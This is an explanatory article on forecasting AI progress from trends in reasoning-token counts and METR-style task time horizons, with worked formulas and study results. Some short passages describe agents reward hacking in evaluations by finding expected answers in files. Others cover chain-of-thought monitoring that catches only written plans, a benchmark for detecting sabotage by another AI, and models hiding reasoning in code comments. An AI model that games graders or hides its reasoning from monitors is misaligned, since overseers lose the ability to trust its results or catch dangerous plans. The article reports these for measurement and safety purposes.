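# Forecasting AI capability and agency from trends in reasoning length: methods, assumptions and track record

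## What do reasoning length, capability and agency mean in a forecast?

Language models are writing longer stretches of reasoning before they answer, and they are completing tasks that take people longer. Forecasters plot these lengths against the models' release dates and extend the trend line to estimate when AI will solve a given class of problem or do a given job without help. The best-known trend line covers software tasks. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

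### Tokens, reasoning models and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. It produces one token at a time, computing each from the text so far. Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model can later use a subtotal it has written, whereas a model that must answer at once has only the computation that produces the answer. The written steps are the model's chain of thought, and the number of tokens in them is the literal length of its reasoning.

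Early chat models wrote out reasoning steps mainly when a user asked for them. A reasoning model writes them by default because its developers trained it to, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader (often a program that checks the answer) scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Lee dates OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to December 2024. Long reasoning takes time and computing power, so companies limit its use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them.

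An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. Software called a scaffold lets the model run commands or open files, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, until the model submits its work or the budget runs out. A result reported for a model on a long task therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

### Three different lengths

Suppose, with invented figures, that six friends come home from a holiday with forty receipts and want to know who owes whom. Some receipts are in a foreign currency, and some are for meals that one person paid for three others. A careful person needs half an hour to work it out. An AI agent reads the receipts, writes 5,000 tokens of working and returns a correct table after two minutes. The task's length is 5,000 when measured in reasoning tokens and 30 minutes when measured in human time. If the model may write only the final table, it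 will probably get the table wrong, though it could still tell four people what each owes for a 60-euro dinner. A model's no-CoT time horizon ("CoT" for chain of thought) measures how much it can reason without writing the steps down. It is the time a person needs for the tasks that the model can still solve this way at a stated success rate.

These lengths can change independently, because reasoning tokens measure one run of one model, while human time depends on the task and the people who do it. Another model might write 50,000 tokens over the same receipts and do no better, and the human time would still be 30 minutes.

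How long an agent runs is a separate quantity from its reasoning length, capability and agency, and readers most often go wrong by confusing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a time horizon as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* recommends watching Claude play a Pokémon video game, in which it wandered for hours through levels that a person finishes in minutes.

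Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. The long tasks that interest forecasters are hard to divide this way. In debugging a complex system, for example, each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

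### Where the horizon came from

The word "horizon" came into AI forecasting through a question about training costs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate in Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, rests on a product:

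training computation = *F* × *H* × *K P*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second (a second at human speed), measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *P* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and *K* and α are constants that determine how the need for training data grows with *P*. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs on average before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. *H* is very short for predicting the next word but might be years for running a company.

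Increasing *H* from one second to one year multiplies the compute required for training by about 30 million. Cotra thought every value from a second to several years was plausible and named *H* as the largest source of uncertainty. The median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, and the range of *H* can account for roughly all of that spread.

Cotra's horizon measures how long feedback takes to arrive in training, which need not match how long a task takes. A customer-service call lasts minutes, but one can judge most of the replies in it immediately, so the effective horizon may be much shorter than the call. Forecasters now use the term in a sense closer to a proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. His *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposes a sliding scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI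 that matches people across most cognitive work. A system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who get time *t* for the task. The time limit applies only to the humans. A one-second AGI can recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI can sit exams and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or write an operating system. The scale more or less ends at one year, since people can almost always break longer projects into parts.

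Ngo argued that the length of a task matters mainly because staying coherent over time is hard. The longer an episode runs, the further a model strays from anything in its training data, and training on long episodes is slow and expensive. A commenter who had helped to design a new type of lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) objected that what a person does during a month-long task matters more than how long it takes. AI might learn to summarise a 10,000-page book relatively early, even if the task takes a person a month, whereas language models might never be able to do a month's work of building up new concepts for an unfamiliar device. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, and claimed only that it would do so closer together than one would expect without the framework. A forecast needs this weaker claim to hold. If it fails, a single number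 for "the length of task AI can do" has little meaning outside the set of tasks used to produce it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) turned the idea, which they credit to both Ngo and Cotra, into a measurement. They narrowed it by testing models only on software and research tasks, and they warn that a one-month time horizon on those tasks would not make a system a one-month AGI.

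### Solving a problem and pursuing a goal

Problem-solving skill is success on a set task, where someone has stated the question and knows what a good answer looks like. Autonomous agency means choosing the steps, noticing and repairing mistakes, and pursuing a goal over time without help. An AI can be better at the first than the second. Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would beat any individual human at writing effective multi-step plans for the real world, while the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. Good plans often amount to trying something, looking at the result and trying again, so writing one achieves little by itself.

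A time horizon on multi-step tasks is partly a measure of agency. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause, 31 from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, both long since superseded. In 12 runs GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up too early. o1 repeated a failed action in 2 runs and gave up too early in 16. Errors of reasoning or mental arithmetic explained only 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's. The two models are only loosely comparable, because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but more than half of each model's failures were failures to persist or recover.

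These tasks measure agency only partly, though, because they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and none tests whether an agent would pick a sensible goal for itself. Definitions of AGI divide along the same line, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human researchers checked. Some definitions require performance on most economically valuable work, while others require a system that forms and pursues complex goals without a human specifying the methods. A system could meet the first standard but not the second, so a forecaster has to say which one the date is for.

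### From a measurement to a date

Making a forecast of this kind always involves measuring a length, fitting a trend, extending it, choosing a threshold, attaching probabilities and eventually scoring the result. A rough early example appears in the comments under Ngo's post, in an exchange that most later disputes about the trend resemble. A reader asked how long it would be until AI could act coherently over several days. Ngo put existing systems at one second, guessed at a tenfold increase every year and a half, rounded a day to 10,000 seconds, and arrived at six to seven years. The starting point and the rate were both guesses, and Ngo called the answer haphazard. The reader replied that growth would start slowly and then speed up, because skill at medium-length tasks would carry over to longer ones and because AI would begin to accelerate AI research.

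Forecasters long lacked a measure of AI capability that they could track over many years. They had benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but benchmarks saturate. As models approach the maximum score, the results no longer separate a good model from a better one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Sarma and colleagues trace the best scores from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, with human experts at roughly 90%. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores mean something different, so the old and new results can't be combined into one long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the remedy, which is to place every task on one scale by how long it takes a human expert. That scale has no maximum, but a given collection of tasks can still saturate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that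 even its enlarged collection was nearly saturated.

Charts of time horizons usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. If the horizon *h* doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months

*h*(*t*) = *h*(0) × 2^(*t*/*D*), and so log₂ *h*(*t*) = log₂ *h*(0) + *t*/*D*.

The right-hand equation describes a straight line that rises by one doubling every *D* months. A straight line on such a chart means that the doubling time is constant and each doubling adds more hours than the last. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run *D* of seven months, at which horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year. If the doubling time shrinks, the line bends upwards even on this axis, and forecasters call the growth superexponential.

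Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because of what Ngo had said a one-month AGI could do and partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Their trend line reached the threshold in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers noise in the data and choices in the fitting, but not the chance that the trend will change or that the test tasks are a poor guide to real work. The researchers regard those two possibilities as most of the uncertainty.

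To capture more of the uncertainty, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, asked forecasters for full probability distributions. One expert's 80% range for the time horizon at which AI would equal human coders ran from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. That range spans about eight doublings, so if each doubling takes seven months, the choice of threshold alone can shift the forecast date by more than four and a half years.

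### Other ways to forecast AI

Sarma and colleagues discuss trend extrapolation alongside other methods, including surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, which suggests that the wording of the question matters a good deal. Forecasting platforms pool many people's guesses. On Metaculus, the community median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. Compute models in Cotra's tradition estimate when enough computing power will be affordable. Cotra's median was around 2050, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a finding that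 Cotra's report underestimated the yearly growth in effective computing power.

Economic models mostly forecast events that come after a capability first exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects jobs and output. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may both be right. Time horizons can inform forecasts of when a capability will exist, but they are little help in forecasting its deployment or economic effects.

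Extrapolation has the advantage of starting from observed performance, whereas surveys start from opinion and Cotra's model starts from contested estimates of the brain's computing power. Its weakness is that it assumes past trends will continue, which no amount of past data can guarantee. According to the review, it is somewhat reassuring that estimates from several independent methods have all moved earlier, but the methods are probably less independent than they sound. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that both AI researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart closely, so surveys and market prices since 2025 are likely to partly reflect the same trend. The 2023 survey came too early to be affected by the chart.

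## What does the growth in written reasoning tell a forecaster?

The number of reasoning tokens is the easiest of the three lengths to collect, because companies charge by the token, every test run produces a count, and nobody has to time a human expert. The count has risen steeply since 2023, but a forecaster can't predict capability just by extending that trend. Equally capable models can differ threefold in how much they write, and a newer model often needs fewer tokens than an older one for the same score.

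### How fast answers lengthened

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, counted the tokens that models released from mid-2023 to April 2025 wrote per question on three tests. The tests were MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems), GPQA diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions) and Mock AIME (practice problems for a harder American mathematics competition). The counts are of output tokens, so they include the final answer as well as the reasoning.

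Among models without reasoning training, answers roughly doubled in length each year. GPT-4 wrote an average of 349 tokens per MATH problem in June 2023, and GPT-4.1 wrote 1,300 in April 2025, a factor of 2.0 a year. Between Claude 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with its long-reasoning mode off), the answers of Anthropic's models grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3 a year, depending on the test. Some of the growth in length therefore came before the first reasoning models were sold, and it continued afterwards in other models.

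Reasoning models wrote much more from the start. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, wrote about 8,000 tokens per Mock AIME problem, eight times as many as the version of GPT-4o released two months later. How fast the length grew from there is hard to say. Seven months after o1-mini, o4-mini wrote 1.8 times as many tokens on the two mathematics tests and 4.2 times as many on GPQA, which correspond to annual growth factors of about 2.6 and 11. Between o1-preview and o3, over the same seven months, answers on MATH got shorter, from 3,640 tokens to 3,219, while accuracy rose from 82% to 98%.

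Epoch's table stops there. For 2026, the best figures come from Artificial Analysis, which runs new models through a set of tests called the Intelligence Index and publishes how many tokens they use. In February, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 74 million tokens on the full set, about three times as many as Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 used 58 million, twice as many as Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reported that the new model used about 40% more tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. A forecast based only on Anthropic's models would have projected steep growth, but GPT-5.2 had used 130 million tokens in the February comparison and still ranked below Opus 4.6.

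### What extra tokens buy

For a single model on a single test, more reasoning usually does mean a higher score, with diminishing returns. Over the middle of the range, accuracy rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token count multiplies by ten:

accuracy = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(tokens)

Here *b* is the gain per tenfold increase, and *a* sets the height of the line. For example, Epoch ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "extended thinking", a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. On Mock AIME, the model averaged 1,436 tokens and scored 22% without extended thinking, and averaged 26,990 tokens and scored 58% with it. The logarithms of the two token counts are 3.157 and 4.431, a difference of 1.274. So *b* = 36 / 1.274, or about 28 points per tenfold increase, and *a* is about −67. The formula predicts 46% at 10,000 tokens and 74% at 100,000.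 Doubling the tokens adds 8.5 points anywhere on the line.

A straight line fits any two points, so this illustrates the formula without testing it. A chart that OpenAI published with o1 has more points. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the chart, in which o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times more computation at answering time. That is 30 points per tenfold increase, close to Claude's 28, but Ord had to estimate the scale of the horizontal axis because OpenAI left the numbers off.

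The line can't go on forever. The formula for Claude gives 102% at a million tokens and less than zero below about 240 tokens, so the true curve must bend at both ends, roughly into a stretched S. Questions also differ in how much working they need, and each tenfold increase in tokens plausibly brings another batch within reach. Gains should shrink near the top because few questions remain, and in many of those the model will lack a fact or an idea that it cannot produce by writing for longer.

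The slope also varies a lot between tests. The same two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet give about 19 points per tenfold increase on MATH and only 8 on GPQA, perhaps because the science questions depend more on what the model already knows. A forecaster who applied the slope from competition mathematics to science questions would overestimate the gain more than threefold. Tests without a maximum score can show how much room there is for improvement. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at its different effort settings on a test of professional work scored with Elo ratings, as in chess. Token use varied about eightfold and the ratings spanned 407 points. Under the usual Elo formula, the top setting would win about nine in ten comparisons with the bottom one.

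*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for the flattening across many models. It grouped them by the half-year of their release and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. In every half-year, the gains shrank as tokens increased, and past some point scores stopped rising. Later groups scored higher at any given token count, and the count at which scores peaked generally grew. But the slope, or how much scores rose with additional tokens, showed no consistent trend. In terms of the formula, progress looks more like growth in *a* than in *b*.

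I would be wrong to lean on the plateau too heavily, though, since the points at different token counts belong to different models.

A weak model that uses many tokens lowers the right-hand end of the curve, which may explain part of the levelling-off. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison by training computation is more informative. Models trained with about a tenth of the computation used for the larger group needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA diamond, about 14 times the larger group's 111,000. Longer reasoning can make up for less training, but it takes many more tokens and works only up to the plateau.

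### Training or thinking time

Reasoning models are trained differently from their predecessors and also write more. A forecaster needs to know how much each change contributed to the gain in capability, because a company can lengthen a model's reasoning immediately by raising a limit, whereas better training takes months and has to keep improving for the trend to continue.

The closest thing to a clean comparison is between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch measured the two models as follows.

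| Model | Mock AIME | MATH level 5 | GPQA diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 8% (593 tokens) | 57% (451 tokens) | 55% (354 tokens) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% (1,436 tokens) | 68% (823 tokens) | 66% (591 tokens) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 58% (26,990 tokens) | 91% (13,667 tokens) | 77% (13,013 tokens) |

In its analysis of what reasoning training achieved, Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses two to three times more tokens than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that extended thinking multiplies this by a further 10 to 20, depending on how much thinking the user allows. The second increase happens within one trained model, so any performance gain from it comes from thinking longer. The first mostly reflects a change in training if, as Epoch assumes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. Anthropic called the newer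 model an upgraded version of the older one, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't establish it.

Epoch compared the steps on one scale by converting each into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training computation an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model. It estimated this from a curve fitted to the training computation and test scores of a family of ordinary models. For o1 and its likely predecessor GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA was about ninefold. For the Claude models, it was between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain means a factor of about three from each, because such gains multiply.

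The even split is fragile, as Epoch itself says. It depends on the thinking budget chosen, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already writes more than its predecessor with extended thinking off, so the "training" step includes some extra thinking time. The formula above can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. If each extra token in the first step was worth as much as in the second, length alone would explain about 11 of the 14 points gained on Mock AIME, 5 of the 11 on MATH and 2 of the 11 on GPQA. The true shares could be quite different, since the older model might not have gained anything by writing more. Reasoning training largely consists of teaching a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, so the effects of training and length can't really be separated.

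Epoch also found that reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models. Performance hardly improved at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, and it improved most in mathematics. Programs can check mathematical answers, which makes training easier, but Epoch found enough exceptions to doubt that this fully explains the pattern.

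Progress across many benchmarks combined sped up when reasoning models arrived. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The difference is hard to attribute to longer reasoning specifically because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes, reasoning tokens, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at answering time all arrived within the same few months. One of the four measures in that analysis, built from a coding test that allows a model only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

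### The same score with fewer tokens

Token counts mislead most in comparisons between models. On GPQA, the small model Llama 3.1-8B wrote 1,043 tokens per question and scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% with a third as many tokens. Length also doesn't always reflect how hard a question is. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* asked models for the capital of Australia and the number of days in February in a leap year. Every model answered correctly, but the reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average.

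The number of tokens needed to reach a given level of skill also changes over time. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort matched that score with about 5 million, Epoch AI reports. A chart of tokens against time would show a drop of almost 90%, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive.

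Epoch gives several reasons why the cost of a given capability falls. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, chips improve, and companies train models to be more concise, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. A better model may also do in one step what its predecessor had to write out in several. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* cites Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5 on a programming test with 76% fewer output tokens. That result makes the doubling from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 a few months later harder to read as a trend, since companies choose how much their models write and can change this with every release.

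A recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra and Fable had the same score on the Intelligence Index, but Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. In the firm's separate index of coding agents, Astra scored 7 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a third of the tokens. Working more briefly may have hurt Astra on the test of professional work, where it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, and its rating was about 45 Elo points lower.

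A token trend therefore measures an input and a large part of the cost, but not all of it. At $50 per million output tokens, Astra's 27,000 tokens come to $1.35, while the average task cost $3.26. Much of the rest presumably pays for text that the model reads, which matters more for agents because they keep rereading their own work.

This makes token counts useful for forecasts of affordability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggests that for users who want the best performance, larger models and heavier reasoning have cancelled out the fall in unit prices, and sometimes outweighed it. The cost of matching last year's performance, by Epoch's very rough estimate, falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that decline continues and carries over from benchmarks to messier work, a task that AI can first do for $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Token counts also help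 in judging a jump in capability. If a new model scores 28 points higher on Mock AIME but wrote ten times as much, the whole gain may have come from longer reasoning, in which case the next 28 points would take another tenfold increase. The trend can't predict on its own when a capability will arrive, because the number of tokens that a task requires also changes over time.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

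If written reasoning accounts for much of recent progress, models that have to answer without it should have improved more slowly. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this in a 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, mainly out of concern for safety. Developers watch for dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only for plans that the model has to write down.

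The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and skills relevant to safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing reasoning before the answer. For each question, the researchers estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the logarithm of this human time. The model's no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

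GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the best models' horizon has doubled every 373 days. If this trend continues, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. But the 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days, so four years of growth could multiply the horizon by anywhere from about 4 to more than 400.

Human times are a weak point, because the researchers had measurements for only some benchmarks, ran small trials for others and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest. As a check, they used a second scale that doesn't need human times. They let one reasoning model, o3-mini, try each question eight times, and took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in a successful attempt as the question's length. This use of token counts is more defensible than any trend across models, because the model is held fixed and the count is therefore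 evidence about the question. On this scale, GPT-5.5 could handle questions of about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571. The interval is narrower partly because it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

When *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions that take a person under a minute and on questions that take an hour, but poorly on those that take five minutes. One reader traced this to a single benchmark, which supplied every task longer than half an hour in the main analysis. The benchmark tests whether a model can spot sabotage by another AI, and its score is how much sabotage the model catches while raising false alarms in only 1% of harmless cases. A model could score well on it for reasons that have little to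 do with an hour of human thought.

The researchers replied that their intervals come from resampling the benchmarks thousands of times, and that dropping any single benchmark barely changes their conclusions about the doubling time. Their full collection contains more long tasks, and including those makes little difference to the trend. The critic accepted some of this but argued that resampling can't correct for a skewed choice of benchmarks, and that closely related benchmarks should be dropped together. A rerun that used only measured human times gave a doubling time of 349 days, close to the original, with an interval from 166 to 1,883 days.

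The objection weakens the projections more than it weakens the present estimate. Tasks near a model's 50% point have the most influence on where the curve crosses it, and for current models those tasks take a few minutes, a length that many benchmarks cover. A 25-minute horizon would be close to the range of task lengths where the main analysis has only one benchmark. Testing the forecast in 2030 would require many more tasks of that length.

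### How much does writing contribute?

Ward and colleagues estimate that the no-CoT horizon doubles every 373 days. They compare this with a doubling time of 182 days, from Kwa and colleagues, for agents that can write without limit. At those rates, the agents' horizon roughly quadruples each year, while the no-CoT horizon roughly doubles. If we take these rates at face value, about half of the agents' progress, counted in doublings, would have happened without written reasoning. Ward and colleagues also find that the two trends diverge after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning.

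That attribution is consistent with the direction of the other evidence, but we can't tell from this comparison what share of the gap is due to written reasoning. The interval for the no-CoT doubling time includes 182 days, so the data don't rule out equal rates. The tasks also differ. Kwa and colleagues' software agents can run a program to see whether it fails, whereas the no-CoT tests in the main analysis mostly ask for short answers to questions from many fields. Tools, feedback and the choice of subject may therefore explain some of the gap.

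Requiring an immediate answer may also understate what the models can do, since reasoning models have had little practice at giving one. But some of the questions test recall, which overstates reasoning ability because a model that has learned more facts will look as if it reasons better. One reader thought the results showed only that models are getting better at producing correct answers directly, and was sceptical of calling that reasoning.

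Even with perfect measurements, subtracting one growth rate from the other wouldn't isolate what writing adds, because the two abilities affect each other. A model that can do three minutes' worth of human thinking in one step needs fewer written steps for a long task and has fewer chances to make a mistake. An improvement in unwritten reasoning therefore also lengthens the agents' horizon, possibly by a larger factor.

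A fairer test would give the same models the same tasks with and without written reasoning. One LessWrong reader hoped that METR would do this with its own task collection. Another explained that it would be hard because models barred from reasoning before they write code can put their reasoning in the code, using long comments or lines that do nothing.

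## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured?

METR gives a model more than a thousand attempts at software tasks and compares its successes and failures with how long each task takes a person. It then fits a curve to the results and uses it to estimate the model's time horizon. The method has changed little since March 2025. The hardest parts have been timing people on long tasks and finding tasks that the best models still fail.

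### Timing people

Each task has written instructions, such as to implement a function or train a classifier, a place to submit an answer and a program that scores the answer. According to METR, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and someone with the right skills can start on one without knowing a company's code or history. That keeps the comparison between people and agents fair, but also makes the tasks more self-contained than most paid work.

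METR then pays contractors to do the tasks as fast as they can. They are professionals in these fields with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's review of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Contractors failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time. The agents had no time limit in the original study and could fail only by submitting something wrong.

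A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For *n* attempts, this is the *n*th root of the times multiplied together. If three people succeed in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7. The geometric mean is less sensitive to a single slow person, and it suits a scale on which each step doubles the time.

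Suppose a fourth person worked for the full eight hours and submitted nothing. The mean excludes that attempt, so the recorded times for hard tasks over-represent people who found them easy. Still, METR thinks its times are too long overall, because a contractor has to learn things that a regular employee already knows. It suggests reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

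Many tasks have no usable timing, because METR could not get one or too few people succeeded, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that this was true of 29% of the 228 tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

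### Running the agents

METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Each run lasts until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Afterwards, staff check that the model had enough tokens, since a low limit can make a capable model look weak.

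Evaluators also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit from the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer in a file. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. The whole evaluation takes at least a week or two.

In January 2026, METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the same tasks in both, which gave some idea of how much the set-up affects the results. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Both models had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts happened to suit them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to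 164, but the change in its success rate was within the noise. A gap of this size between two models tested in different set-ups is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Fitting the curve

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success *p* to a task's human time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂(*t*)

The logarithm on the left is natural, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A higher α means better performance at every task length. β sets how steeply performance falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of human time multiplying the odds by e^(−β). Fitting the model means finding the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

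Some tasks are closely related, and a model that solves one will often solve the rest. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of nine counts as three tasks.

The horizons follow from the formula. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(*t*) = α/β and

*h*₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80%, the odds are 4, so log₂(*t*) = (α − ln 4)/β and

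*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ · 2^(−ln 4/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, for example, has an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours. Since ln 4 is 1.386, the exponent is −1.386/0.6 = −2.31, and 2^−2.31 is about 1/5, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the model has a 90% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

The 99% horizon would be under four minutes. METR does not report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. Anyone who needs near-perfect reliability has to extrapolate from the curve, and its shape at that end is mostly an assumption.

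A model can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR examined its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If METR's curve were right and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

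Running a model on the same task a seventh time adds little information, so only adding more tasks can narrow the error bars much. METR computes its 95% intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for mistakes in the human times, which stay the same in every resample.

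### How the task collection changed

The original collection, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues combined tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, with 66 new tasks that were much shorter. They needed the short tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), justified the method on the grounds that the time a task took humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

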